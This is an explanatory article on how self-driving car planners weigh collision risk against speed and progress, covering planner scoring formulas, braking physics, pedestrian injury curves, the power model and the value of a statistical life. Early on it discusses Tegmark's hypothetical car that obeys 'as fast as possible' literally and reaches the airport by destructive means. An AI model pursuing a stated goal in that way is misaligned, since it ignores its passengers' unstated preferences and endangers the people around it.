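# How self-driving cars should trade safety against speed and the other objectives they are given

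## What does a self-driving car optimise, and what does a speed command change?

A self-driving car is a road vehicle in which software, not a person, steers, brakes and sets the speed. Its makers give it several goals: reach the destination, avoid collisions, obey traffic law, give passengers a smooth ride, and take no longer than necessary. These goals conflict most plainly over speed, because a faster car arrives sooner but has less room for error. How the car responds to a request to hurry depends on how its engineers built those goals in.

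### The airport thought experiment

In *Friendly AI*, an excerpt from his book *Life 3.0*, Max Tegmark (2017) takes that request to an extreme in a well-known thought experiment. A passenger tells a future self-driving car to get to the airport as fast as possible. The car takes the words literally, and the passenger arrives "chased by helicopters and covered in vomit". If he protests that he never wanted this, the car can fairly answer that he asked for it. Tegmark, a physicist, is president of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with the risks of powerful technology. The institute's undated introduction to AI, *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, uses nearly the same sentence as an example of a machine that pursues a harmless goal by destructive means.

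Tegmark's point is that people leave widely shared preferences, such as a dislike of vomiting, out of their requests because a human listener will fill them in. Nate Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, quotes a more formal version from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that when an objective depends on only some of the variables, an optimiser "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". The airport objective includes only arrival time, so the car can let speed, cornering force and police attention reach whatever levels the fastest trip produces.

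The airport story leaves out much about real cars. Nobody in it gets hurt, although the main danger of a fast car is that it hits someone. The car also seems to have no goals until the passenger speaks, whereas a real one has a speed cap and penalties for collisions before anyone gets in. The story also has no uncertainty. In *The folly of trolleys*, Heather Roff (2018) made that criticism of the trolley problem, in which an onlooker must choose who dies under a runaway tram. She argued that real cars make a long sequence of choices on incomplete information, so the ethics lies mostly in which objectives engineers pick and how they rank them or trade them off. Her argument also applies to the airport story, where the question is which part of the car's decision-making the command "as fast as possible" changes.

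### From sensors to steering

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the steps a working robotaxi's software follows. The software combines data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) into one picture of the road. It predicts what other road users will do, generates possible paths for the car, and passes them to a separate layer that checks them. Aurora's self-driving trucks use a similar process. In *AI Alignment* (2024), Drew Bagnell describes a system that proposes many possible behaviours, ranks them, starts on the best one, and repeats the process many times per second.

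Neither company's account puts numbers on the trade-offs. For those it helps to look at a research planner, the planner being the part of the software that compares possible paths and speeds and picks one. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, set out every step of theirs, PDM-Closed, which formed the core of the winning entry in that year's nuPlan competition. nuPlan is a simulator built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving. It hands the planner a perfect picture of its surroundings, so sensing drops out. The rest goes as follows:

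1. The planner searches a lane map for the shortest route to the destination and takes the centre line of those lanes.
2. It forecasts the next eight seconds by assuming that every nearby vehicle, pedestrian and cyclist keeps its present speed and direction.
3. It generates 15 candidate paths, from five target speeds (20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 per cent of the speed limit) and three positions in the lane. Each candidate slows for a vehicle ahead.
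4. It simulates four seconds of each candidate, scores the results, and selects the highest score.
5. If even the best candidate would collide within two seconds, an emergency brake overrides it.

Dauner and colleagues found that with a single target speed instead of five, the car drove aggressively in some situations and made too little progress in others. Comparing several options raised the simulator's driving score from 76–77 to 92–93 out of 100. Learned planners have since outperformed PDM-Closed. On NAVSIM, a related benchmark, *Driving on Registers* (Kirby, Boulch and colleagues, 2026) reports 93.7 for its own system, 89.1 for PDM-Closed and 94.8 for a human driver.

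### What goes into the score

A self-driving car combines its goals when it scores possible drives, using a formula called the objective function. Engineers call it a reward when they maximise it and a cost when they minimise it; the two differ only in sign. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) found flaws in nearly all the published driving rewards it checked. It lists what such a formula ought to cover: progress, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear, the passengers' experience, and effects on everyone outside the car. The formula has to combine all of these into one number, and weights set how much each item counts against the others.

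Dauner and colleagues' *Supplementary Material* (2023) gives the weights for PDM-Closed. In words, the formula is:

score = (no collision × on the road × right direction) × (5 × time-to-collision + 5 × progress + 2 × comfort) ÷ 12

Every item runs from 0 to 1. The items in the first bracket are multiplied together, so a zero in any of them makes the whole score zero. A candidate gets a zero if it would hit a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian through its own fault, and a half if it would hit a traffic cone. The items in the second bracket are added, and *Driving on Registers* says that added items "allow compromise between the metrics". For time-to-collision, a candidate scores 1 if it always stays more than 0.95 seconds from an impact, assuming everyone holds their course, and 0 otherwise. Progress is the distance covered along the route, relative to the best candidate that breaks none of the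 multiplied rules. Comfort requires acceleration and jolts to stay under set thresholds.

The destination affects the car's plan through the route and the progress term. Speed affects it through the progress term and the candidates' target speeds. The law affects it partly through the multipliers and partly before scoring, since no candidate aims above the speed limit and the car treats a red light as a stationary obstacle.

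nuPlan grades finished drives with a slightly different formula, and two of its details bear on speed. Keeping to the limit is an added item there, with a weight of 4 out of 16, so speeding lowers the grade without voiding it. And a car that covers less than a fifth of the distance the recorded human driver covered gets zero, the same grade as one that runs over a pedestrian. There is a reason for this (a car that never moves is useless), but it puts a heavy thumb on the scale. The human yardstick tilts things further. The recorded drivers frequently broke the speed limit, and Dauner and colleagues concluded that a law-abiding planner could hardly ever earn full marks for progress. NAVSIM's newer formula makes running a red light a multiplier, yet, according to *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026), it waives a penalty wherever the human driver broke the same rule.

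In a simulator, a multiplier can act as an absolute ban on collisions because the simulator can check whether one happened. On the road, the software has only estimates. Suppose a planner multiplies by its estimated probability of avoiding a collision, uses the weights above, and compares two candidates that both get full marks for time-to-collision and comfort. The first is certain to be safe and has progress of 0.6, so it scores 0.83. The second has progress of 0.7 and a 2 per cent chance of a collision. It scores 0.86, so the planner chooses it. The numbers are invented, but in any formula of this shape, extra progress can outweigh a higher risk of collision once a probability replaces the zero.

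### Trade-offs that nobody wrote down

Some systems contain no such formula. In an end-to-end system, one neural network turns sensor signals into driving commands, and engineers train it on recorded driving. Tesla's vice president Ashok Elluswamy, quoted by the Tesla news site Teslarati, says that a car constantly faces small value judgments, such as whether to drive round a puddle or briefly use an empty oncoming lane, and that a network trained on human data learns to make them as people do. No engineer sets a weight on progress, so the network learns its balance between haste and caution from the drivers in the data. If they sped, as nuPlan's drivers did, the network will tend to speed too unless someone corrects for it.

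Competitors object that nobody can inspect a balance of this kind. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) warns of "black box failures" in pure end-to-end designs, and the company's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, told Axios in August 2026 that even the largest models hallucinate. Waymo and Tesla each have a commercial interest in their own design, and neither argument shows which design crashes less.

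In practice, some systems combine the two approaches. Bagnell describes a ranking that Aurora learns largely from expert human drivers, by searching for the reward that makes their driving most probable. This is inverse reinforcement learning, the technique Tegmark singled out as a way for machines to pick up unstated preferences. Aurora also adds "invariants", rules from the traffic code that every drive must meet. Kirby and colleagues' planner goes from camera images to a path, as an end-to-end system does, but it gives each candidate path six separate scores for things such as collisions, comfort and progress. Engineers can change the weights on those scores after training, so an end-to-end car can have an adjustable trade-off if its designers build one in.

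### Who is driving when the request comes

A speed command is any instruction or setting a person uses to ask the car to go faster or slower, or to arrive sooner. Its meaning depends on who is responsible for the driving. A driver-assistance system steers and controls speed, but a human must supervise it and remains the driver. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a driver-assistance system, even though it can handle most city driving. An automated driving system (ADS), such as the one in Waymo's robotaxis, does all the driving within its approved conditions without human supervision.

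A driver who turns up the speed of an assistance system is still watching the road and can brake. A passenger in an ADS may be asleep and, even if awake, has no better view of a cyclist behind a parked van than the car has. The software is then the only driver, so it must be able to grant a request for more speed in part or refuse it. Waymo argues that improving a driver-assistance system until it needs no driver is "a false summit", because a supervising human helps the software through situations it would otherwise have to handle alone. Waymo has a commercial reason to think so, but the argument applies with some force to speed, because evidence that a setting is tolerable with an alert human supervising doesn't establish that it is tolerable without one.

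### Replacing, reweighting and choosing among safe options

Within the planner, a speed command can replace the objective, change a weight, or choose only among options that have already passed a safety test. An invented example shows how much these differ. A car is on a street with a 50 km/h limit when a cyclist pulls out round a parked van. The planner scores four candidates with the PDM-Closed formula.

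| Candidate | Progress | Time-to-collision | Comfort | Collision forecast | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h, gentle | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | no | 0.83 |
| 40 km/h, one sharp brake | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | no | 0.75 |
| 50 km/h, close pass | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | no | 0.42 |
| 50 km/h, straight on | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | yes | 0 |

With no speed command, the car takes the gentle option. Now the passenger asks to reach the airport as fast as possible.

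If the request replaces the objective, only the progress column counts, and the close pass and the collision tie for first place. The car in Tegmark's story has this kind of objective. Even with it, a planner like PDM-Closed would not get the car chased by helicopters, because it never generates a candidate above the speed limit and its emergency brake operates outside the score. To behave like Tegmark's car, a car would need both a bad objective and a planner with no other limits.

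If the request changes a weight, the result depends on the size of the change. The weight on progress starts at 5. Above 10, the car switches to 40 km/h, which saves time but gives the passenger a jolt. Above 25, it switches to the close pass, which puts the burden on the cyclist. No weight on progress makes it choose the forecast collision, as long as the forecast is a certain zero and not a probability. The same weight controls both switches, and its setting doesn't show when the burden shifts from the person who made the request to someone who didn't. Kirby and colleagues present run-time weights as a convenience for users with different tastes, some of whom may want faster progress and accept a rougher ride. The version they tuned for caution did better on safety and comfort but made less progress.

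If the passenger's request affects only the choice among safe options, the planner first discards every candidate that fails the collision or time-to-collision test, then takes the fastest of the rest. The car does 40 km/h, however much of a hurry the passenger is in. Waymo's validation layer could support this arrangement because it checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic law, and acts as a "hard backstop" when a path breaks a limit or risks a collision. The choice of route can also save time. PDM-Closed picks its route by length, and picking it by expected travel time instead could get the passenger to the airport sooner without changing how the car passes the cyclist or anyone else.

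The safety test also has a weakness, because someone has to choose its threshold. PDM-Closed sets it at 0.95 seconds from impact, and a car told to take the fastest permitted option will tend to drive right up to that limit. Any margin beyond it becomes one of Russell's unconstrained variables, because extra margin slows the car and nothing in the instruction rewards it.

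## How much danger does extra speed add?

A faster car needs more road to stop, so it has more collisions, and it carries more energy into each one. Simple mechanics gives the size of both effects in a single emergency, while the evidence for whole roads comes from crash records.

### Stopping distance and impact speed

A car keeps moving in two stages after a hazard appears. During the reaction time t it continues at its original speed v and covers a distance vt. Then the brakes slow it at a steady rate a. The speed falls to zero in v/a seconds, at an average of v/2, so the car covers a further v²/(2a). The stopping distance is the sum:

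d = vt + v²/(2a)

Doubling the speed doubles the distance a car travels before it starts braking and quadruples the distance it travels while braking. The International Transport Forum's *Speed and Crash Risk* (2018) puts a human driver's average reaction time at about one second. The table uses that figure and assumes hard braking on a dry road (7 m/s²) and a computer that starts braking 0.2 seconds after detecting a person.

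| Speed | Braking distance | Total, human (1 s) | Total, computer (0.2 s) | Saved by the computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 5.0 m | 13.3 m | 6.6 m | 50% |
| 50 km/h | 13.8 m | 27.7 m | 16.6 m | 40% |
| 100 km/h | 55.1 m | 82.9 m | 60.7 m | 27% |

Fast reactions cut a large share of the stopping distance at town speeds, but a smaller share at higher speeds, where braking accounts for more of the distance. Poor grip also reduces the benefit. If the car can brake at only 3 m/s², the computer's saving at 50 km/h drops from 40 to 24 per cent. Making the computer react even faster would help little, since a computer with no delay at all would stop just 2.8 metres shorter at 50 km/h. The computer-driven car at 50 km/h still needs more road to stop than an attentive human driving at 30 km/h.

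If the car can't stop in time, its speed at impact is

√(v² − 2as)

where s is the distance left for braking once the reaction time is over. Brakes remove the same amount of energy in every metre, and energy depends on the square of speed, so a fast car loses little speed in its first metres of braking. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a van 13.5 metres ahead. A human driver at 30 km/h stops just short. A human driver at 50 km/h has travelled 13.9 metres before the brakes act, and hits the pedestrian at the full 50. The computer-driven car hits at 24 km/h if it was doing 50, and at 42 km/h if it was doing 60. An extra 10 km/h of travelling speed has become an extra 18 km/h at impact.

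A safety margin fixed in seconds gives less protection at higher speeds, because a faster car needs more time to brake. PDM-Closed's threshold of 0.95 seconds from a collision has this problem. At 30 km/h, the car travels 7.9 metres in that time, which is enough for the computer in the table to stop before a stationary obstacle. At 50 km/h, it travels 13.2 metres, which is less than the braking distance alone.

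### What the impact does to a pedestrian

The newest US estimate comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that car insurers fund. *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States* (Monfort and Mueller, 2024) analysed 202 crashes from 2015 to 2022 in which the front of a car, SUV or pickup hit a pedestrian aged 16 or over. Investigators had estimated each impact speed from evidence at the scene, crash reconstructions and, in some cases, the vehicle's data recorder. Monfort and Mueller weighted the crashes to match the national mix of injuries, then fitted an S-shaped curve of risk against speed. The estimated risk of death is 10 per cent at an impact speed of 50 km/h, 25 per cent at 59, 50 per cent at 68 and 90 per cent at 86.

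Serious injuries begin at much lower speeds than deaths do. The chance of a serious or fatal injury is 10 per cent at 24 km/h, the impact speed in the example above, and reaches 50 per cent at 49 km/h. For an average pedestrian and vehicle, Monfort and Mueller's formulas put the risk of death at 0.4 per cent at 24 km/h. At 42 km/h, the risk is about 3 per cent for death and 37 per cent for serious injury or worse. An objective function that counted only deaths would miss most of the harm a car can do at town speeds.

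The height of a vehicle's bonnet matters too. In Monfort and Mueller's model, a 33-centimetre increase, from the bonnet height of a typical car to that of a typical pickup, raised the risk of serious injury or death from 29 to 60 per cent. The estimated risk of death alone rose from 2.7 to 12 per cent, but the sample included so few deaths that this difference could be due to chance. Their curve for car-height vehicles was close to one based on German crashes, most of which involved ordinary cars.

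A larger body of evidence gives higher risks. In *The relationship between impact speed and the probability of pedestrian fatality*, Hussain, Feng and colleagues (2019) pooled 15 studies of deaths covering 36,138 pedestrians, most of them from a single Japanese study. They estimate that a pedestrian's risk of death is 10 per cent at an impact speed of 37 km/h and 50 per cent at 59 km/h, with the odds of death rising by 11 per cent for each extra km/h. These estimates are probably too high, because only five of the 20 studies in their wider analysis, which also covered injuries, had corrected for unrepresentative samples.

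The same problem explains why older estimates are so high. The Federal Highway Administration's *Synthesis of Safety Research Related to Speed and Speed Management* (1998), a US government review, repeats a European estimate that 45 per cent of pedestrians die when hit at 48 km/h and 85 per cent at 64. Early researchers used records that contained too many severe crashes, because crashes that leave a pedestrian with only bruises often go unrecorded. Hussain and colleagues give an example. If 10 of every 100 pedestrian crashes in a country are fatal, but a researcher's sample has 3 deaths in 20 crashes, the estimated risk is 15 per cent instead of 10. At 60 km/h, early studies put the risk of death at 80–90 per cent, while a later review that allowed for the bias put it at about 20. The corrected risk is lower at every speed, but it still rises with speed, and slowing down still reduces it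 by a large proportion.

### The power model

Injury curves start from the moment of impact, so they leave out the crashes that a slower car avoids altogether. The power model covers both effects. The Swedish researcher Göran Nilsson proposed it after studying changes to rural speed limits, and Nilsson (2004), in *Traffic Safety Dimensions and the Power Model*, sets out the reasoning. The number of injury crashes changes with the square of the mean speed of traffic. The chance that an injury crash is fatal also changes with the square. Multiplying the two gives a fourth power:

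fatal crashes after = fatal crashes before × (new mean speed ÷ old mean speed)⁴

A 10 per cent rise in mean speed predicts 46 per cent more fatal crashes. Deaths rise slightly more, because the number of people killed in each fatal crash also goes up.

The squares come from kinetic energy, but no law of physics requires crash numbers to follow energy, so the model has to be tested against road data. The data show that it reliably predicts the direction of a change, but not the exact size. In 1979 Sweden cut the limit on some roads from 110 to 90 km/h to save fuel, and mean speed fell from 105 to 94. The model predicts 36 per cent fewer fatal crashes. The actual fall was 52 per cent, with a margin of error from 10 to 90. When Denmark lowered its urban limit from 60 to 50 km/h in 1985, deaths fell by 24 per cent, against a prediction of 20. Hungary made the same change in 1993, and mean speed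 fell from 57 to 52.5 km/h. The International Transport Forum reports an 18 per cent drop in deaths after correction for other trends, where the fourth power would give 28.

Rune Elvik, of Norway's Institute of Transport Economics, has spent years re-estimating the exponent. *The Power Model of the relationship between speed and road safety* (Elvik, 2009) used 526 estimates from 115 studies and found smaller effects in towns than on rural roads. For deaths, the exponents were 4.6 on rural roads and motorways and 3.0 on urban streets. The urban figure is weak because its confidence interval runs from −0.5 to 6.5. Those data alone could not rule out that speed has no effect on urban deaths, though the injury curves make that very hard to believe. *Updated estimates of the relationship between speed and road safety* (Elvik, Vadeby and colleagues, 2019) used only studies with data from after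 2000 and got exponents of 5.5 for deaths and 3.9 for injury crashes. Elvik and his colleagues had just 18 estimates for deaths, and their results at the highest speeds were so implausible that they preferred figures based on speeds of 95 km/h and below.

The power model also has the odd implication that slowing from 30 to 20 km/h cuts deaths by the same percentage as slowing from 90 to 60, because it depends only on the ratio of speeds. Elvik and colleagues therefore tested an exponential model, which depends on the difference in km/h, and it fitted the data about equally well. Each extra km/h in that model multiplies deaths by e^0.08, or about 1.08. For a rise from 50 to 55 km/h, the exponential model gives 49 per cent more deaths, close to the 46 per cent from the power model with an exponent of 4. The choice of exponent matters more, since 3.0 gives 33 per cent and 5.5 gives 69.

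All these figures describe the average speed of traffic under human drivers, whereas a speed command changes the speed of one computer-driven car. Some evidence suggests that risk rises similarly with the speed of a single car. *Travelling Speed and the Risk of Crash Involvement* (Kloeden, McLean and colleagues, 1997) compared 151 cars that had crashed in Adelaide with 604 others passing the same places at the same time of day and week. Above 60 km/h, the risk of a crash causing injury doubled with every extra 5 km/h. However, the comparison did not control for other reckless behaviour, which may be more common among drivers who speed. Elvik and colleagues re-analysed this study and two similar ones with a different method, and found that risk rose with a driver's own speed in much the same way as with the speed of traffic, perhaps a little less steeply.

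The effect of extra speed is less certain for computer drivers than for human ones. Better reactions should reduce the number of crashes at any given speed, but they won't necessarily make speed matter less. Elvik and colleagues suggest they could make it matter more, because an old car might crash at both 50 and 55 km/h, while a car with good emergency braking might avoid the crash at 50 but not at 55. The example of the pedestrian behind the van is consistent with this. Starting from 50 km/h, driving 10 km/h faster raises the impact speed by 10 km/h for the human and 18 km/h for the computer.

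### Minutes saved, and who carries the risk

Each extra km/h saves a car less time and adds more risk than the one before. The next table shows this for a 10-kilometre urban trip at a steady speed, assuming that risk rises with the fourth power of speed. This is a simplification, because the fourth-power model was built for whole roads rather than single trips.

| Speed | Trip time | Saved by the last 10 km/h | Fatal crashes relative to 50 km/h |
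|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 20.0 min | – | 0.13 |
| 40 km/h | 15.0 min | 5.0 min | 0.41 |
| 50 km/h | 12.0 min | 3.0 min | 1.00 |
| 60 km/h | 10.0 min | 2.0 min | 2.07 |
| 70 km/h | 8.6 min | 1.4 min | 3.84 |

Driving 10 km at a steady 60 km/h instead of 50 km/h saves two minutes and doubles the risk of a fatal crash. Real trips save less time, because a car that drives faster between traffic lights often waits longer at the next one. The risk on any single trip is tiny at either speed, so knowing that it doubles isn't enough to decide whether saving two minutes is worth it. That also depends on how much value we place on time and on life.

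The danger of extra speed also depends on who is at risk, which the power model does not show because it adds all deaths together. People in a crash are injured by the sudden change in their own speed, which depends on the masses involved. If a 1,500 kg car at 50 km/h hits a 75 kg pedestrian and the two briefly move together, conservation of momentum gives them a common speed of 47.6 km/h. The pedestrian's speed changes by almost 48 km/h. The passengers' speed changes by 2.4 km/h, and they may feel little more than the braking.

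When a car hits another vehicle or a tree, its occupants take some of the force, but the car's structure, belts and airbags spread it over a longer time. The International Transport Forum says that most unprotected people survive an impact only up to about 30 km/h, while a modern car can protect its occupants up to 50 km/h in a side collision and a safe car up to 70 km/h head-on. Above those speeds, the danger to occupants also climbs steeply. According to one analysis in the Federal Highway Administration's review, a driver's risk of death rises with the fourth power of the change in speed during the crash, and passes 50 per cent at about 96 km/h.

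When passengers ask for more speed, who bears the added risk therefore depends on the road. On a motorway closed to pedestrians, the passengers bear a good part of it, along with people in other vehicles. On a street with people walking and cycling, the passengers save time, but people outside the car bear most of the risk.

### Do speed differences matter more than speed?

Some researchers have argued that speed itself is not the main danger. In 1964 David Solomon compared the speeds of 10,000 drivers involved in crashes on rural highways with the speeds of ordinary traffic. Crash rates were lowest near the average speed and rose the further drivers were from it, in either direction. Ezra Hauer offered an explanation in 1971, which was that a car travelling at the median speed overtakes, or is overtaken by, the fewest others. The economist Charles Lave concluded in 1985 that policy should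 aim to reduce the spread of speeds, which meant acting against slow drivers as well as fast ones. If Lave was right, a self-driving car that keeps to the limit while everyone else speeds could be a hazard, and a passenger who tells it to keep up would make the road safer.

Later evidence has weakened the slow side of Solomon's U-shaped curve, which suggests that slow drivers crash more often. Solomon took crash speeds from police and drivers' reports, and many of his slow vehicles were probably stopping, turning or joining the road. A later Indiana study, described by the Federal Highway Administration, used trained investigators and sensors in the road surface. Turning vehicles accounted for 44 per cent of its crashes. With those removed, risk hardly varied within 25 km/h of the average speed, although vehicles much further from it, slow or fast, still crashed at six times the average rate.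 Overtaking conflicts do not explain many deaths either, since only 5 per cent of fatal US crashes in 1996 involved vehicles travelling in the same direction. In *Travelling speed and the risk of crash involvement*, Kloeden, Ponte and McLean (2001) found that risk rose exponentially at high speeds on both urban and rural roads. The International Transport Forum notes that recent studies of this kind found no added risk for drivers below the average speed.

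Roads with a wide spread of speeds tend to have more crashes, but that would be true even if each driver's risk depended only on their own speed. *A comprehensive and unified framework for analysing the effects on injuries* (Elvik, 2019) shows why with a model of Norwegian roads where traffic averages 76 km/h. In the model, narrowing the spread without changing the average cuts deaths by about 8 per cent, entirely because the fastest drivers, who had the highest risk, slow down. The model leaves out conflicts between vehicles, so it doesn't show whether they add to the danger.

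Conflicts between vehicles travelling at different speeds probably do some harm. The International Transport Forum cites a review of 13 studies that used sensors in motorway surfaces. Nearly all of them linked a wide spread of speeds to a higher risk of crashing, though most of those crashes probably damaged only vehicles. A self-driving car therefore has some reason not to drive very slowly on a fast motorway. It has much less reason to match the fastest traffic, because in Elvik's model a driver 20 km/h above the average has nearly five times the average driver's death rate. These findings are also no reason to speed up on a street where the slowest road users are pedestrians.

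## What price on life does a chosen speed imply?

A driver who goes faster to save time accepts a higher chance that somebody dies. Dividing the monetary value of the time saved by the added chance of a death gives a price per expected death. Governments use such a price, the value of a statistical life (VSL), to decide whether a safer road is worth its cost. The VSL is the total amount of money people give up for small reductions in risk that together prevent one expected death.

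### What the value of a statistical life measures

Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 a year to cut their own chance of dying that year by one in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, so their value of a statistical life (VSL) is $10 million. Nobody can tell whose death was prevented, so this is not the value of any particular person's life. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016), which uses much the same example, stresses that the VSL is the value of reductions in risk, not of "life as such".

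The method works only for small risks. Someone who pays $1,000 to remove a risk of one in 10,000 may well pay $2,000 to remove a risk twice as large. But she probably can't pay $10 million to escape certain death, and she would hardly accept $10 million to die. The department therefore warns against using a constant VSL when the payment is a substantial part of a person's income.

In the 1960s and 1970s, analysts valued a life by the victim's expected earnings, which gives almost no value to someone who has retired. Economists now look at how people trade money for safety, or say they would. Some use surveys to ask what people would pay, though the answers often don't rise in proportion to the risk. Others study purchases such as safer cars. Most of the evidence comes from wages. If a job carries an extra yearly risk of death of one in 10,000 and pays $1,000 a year more than a similar job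 without that risk, the workers' value of a statistical life (VSL) is $10 million. The calculation assumes that workers know the risk and that the economist has allowed for all other differences between the jobs.

The US Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life depends on which studies the department trusts. Its 2008 guidance relied mostly on reviews of older research and gave $5.8 million. For the 2013 guidance, it consulted five economists, who advised it to use only recent wage studies based on a full count of workplace deaths. The department found 15 such studies, kept nine, and averaged them to get $9.1 million. It rejected two partly because their results, $22 million and $36 million, were implausibly high. Since then it has kept the method and adjusted the figure for inflation and real incomes. The current version of its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical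 Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives $11.6 million for 2020, $13.7 million for 2024 and $14.2 million for 2025.

The same method would give a lower figure for a poorer country. Ted Miller's comparison of countries, one of the studies behind the 2008 guidance, found that the VSL rises by about 1 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in income. On that estimate, a country with half the average income of the United States would have a VSL of about $7 million.

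### What American states accepted for faster roads

*Using mandated speed limits to measure the value of a statistical life* (Ashenfelter and Greenstone, 2004) estimates the price placed on life from US states' decisions about speed limits. In 1974 Congress imposed a national limit of 55 mph (89 km/h) to save fuel. In 1987 it let states raise the limit to 65 mph (105 km/h) on rural interstates only, the long-distance motorways outside towns. Forty states did so immediately.

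*Estimating the Value of a Statistical Life* (2004), a companion paper by Ashenfelter and Greenstone, found almost no relationship between speeds and deaths in the raw data, probably because drivers slow down on dangerous roads and in bad weather. A simple comparison of the two would therefore not have worked. The new limit changed speeds for a reason unconnected with the weather or the road. Using data from 1982 to 1993, the two economists compared seven states that kept the old limit with the 21 states that raised it and had reliable speed records. They also compared rural interstates with urban interstates and other main rural roads in the same states, where the limit had to stay at 55 mph. A bad winter or a recession would affect all of a state's roads, so comparing roads within a state largely removes its effect.

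Average speed on the affected roads rose by about 4 per cent, or 2.5 mph, and the death rate rose by roughly 35 per cent. Drivers saved about 125,000 hours for each additional death. At the average wage of $12.33 an hour, that time was worth $1.54 million in 1997 dollars, with a sampling error of about a third. The 125,000 hours amount to 14 years. If a typical victim would otherwise have lived another 40 years, each additional death took away nearly three times as much time as drivers saved.

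The rise in deaths is surprisingly large, since the power model predicts only 17 per cent from a 4 per cent rise in speed. If 17 per cent were right, drivers would have saved about twice as many hours per death, and the implied price on life would double to about $3 million.

Ashenfelter and Greenstone treat $1.54 million as an upper bound on the value of a statistical life in the states that raised their limits. A state that valued a life at $5 million would not have accepted an extra death for every $1.54 million worth of time saved, so the states that raised their limits must have valued a life at $1.54 million or less. This reasoning assumes that legislators knew the likely effects and voted as a typical driver would want. The economists think both assumptions are plausible, because a widely circulated 1984 report had set out the effects of higher limits and none of the states later reversed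 its decision.

The state estimates ranged from minus $1.1 million in Arkansas to $9.7 million in Wisconsin, a spread that chance alone could explain. Only three of the 21 were statistically significant, and those three averaged $2.3 million, against $1.1 million for all 21. If each state had been a separate study and journals had published only the significant ones, the published VSL would have been about twice the average for all 21. Ashenfelter and Greenstone suspect that other VSL estimates have the same bias. If they are right about the wage studies, the official US figure is also too high.

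Deaths are only part of the cost of speed. van Benthem (2015), in *What is the optimal speed limit on freeways?*, studied the 1987 and 1996 speed limit increases in California, Oregon and Washington, and added non-fatal crashes, fuel, climate damage and the health effects of exhaust fumes. For each list of costs, he calculated the highest VSL at which the 1987 increase would still have been worthwhile. That VSL was $5.1 million in 2006 dollars when he counted only fatal crashes, not far from the $7.4 million the US Environmental Protection Agency used. It fell to $2.0 million when he included all the other costs except adult health, and to $0.9 million when he included adult health too. He concluded that the higher limits' costs to society were two to seven times their benefits. The health effects are the least certain part of this estimate, and they would be smaller now because newer cars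 pollute less at these speeds.

Some researchers doubt that the higher limits caused more deaths. Lave and Elias argued in 1993 that the change freed highway patrols from enforcing 55 mph on the interstates and let them move to more dangerous roads, an important effect that studies of single roads miss. Access Magazine's *Deja Vu All Over Again* reports that statewide death rates fell by 3.4 to 5.1 per cent in states that raised their limits, relative to states that kept theirs. If so, those states saved time without losing lives, and their decision implies no price on life. But Farmer (2019), in *The effects of higher speed limits on traffic fatalities*, found that a 5 mph increase in a state's maximum limit was associated with an 8.5 per cent higher death rate on interstates and freeways between 1993 and 2017. The patrol argument also has little bearing on a self-driving car, because one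 car driving faster does not free police for other work.

### The cheapest speed

The same trade-off can be turned round. Given a price on life and a price on time, a short calculation finds the speed that costs least. For each kilometre driven at speed v, the cost is

C(v) = w/v + VSL × r₀ × (v/v₀)⁴

A kilometre takes 1/v hours, and w is the value of an hour, so w/v is the cost of the time. In the second term, r₀ is the expected number of deaths per kilometre at a reference speed v₀, and the fourth power comes from the power model. Driving faster lowers the first term and raises the second. The total is smallest where the two changes cancel:

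w/v² = 4 × VSL × r₀ × v³/v₀⁴

v = (w × v₀⁴ ÷ (4 × VSL × r₀))^(1/5)

For one passenger, the US Department of Transportation's *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026) gives w as $21.80 an hour and the VSL as $13.7 million, both in 2024 dollars. The transport research group TRIP, in *Addressing America's Traffic Safety Crisis* (2026), puts the US death rate for 2025 at 1.10 per 100 million vehicle miles, or 6.8 per billion kilometres. A press release from NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency, *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (2026), estimates the rate for the first half of 2026 at 1.02 per 100 million miles. But the rate for the first half of 2025 was also lower than that for the full year, so the full-year figure is the safer choice. The reference speed of 80 km/h is an assumption.

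With these inputs, the cheapest speed is 75 km/h. The last column of the table shows the VSL at which each speed would be the cheapest.

| Speed | Time cost per km | Deaths per billion km | Cost of deaths per km | Total per km | Implied VSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 72.7¢ | 0.1 | 0.2¢ | 72.9¢ | $1.3 billion |
| 60 km/h | 36.3¢ | 2.2 | 3.0¢ | 39.3¢ | $42 million |
| 75 km/h | 29.1¢ | 5.3 | 7.2¢ | 36.3¢ | $14 million |
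| 90 km/h | 24.2¢ | 10.9 | 15.0¢ | 39.2¢ | $5.5 million |
| 120 km/h | 18.2¢ | 34.6 | 47.4¢ | 65.6¢ | $1.3 million |

The implied price of a life falls with the fifth power of speed, so going from 90 to 100 km/h cuts it by 41 per cent. The total cost changes much less. Driving at 60 km/h costs almost exactly as much as driving at 90, although five times as many people die at 90. If a car chose its speed to minimise this total, a small error in any input could therefore shift that speed a long way between 60 and 90.

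Suppose the passenger is about to miss a flight and the car counts her time at ten times the usual rate. The cheapest speed becomes 119 km/h, and expected deaths per kilometre rise by a factor of 6.3. That factor is 10 to the power of 0.8, regardless of the VSL, the death rate or the reference speed. On a 30-kilometre trip, she arrives nine minutes sooner, and the chance that the trip kills someone rises by about one in 1.2 million.

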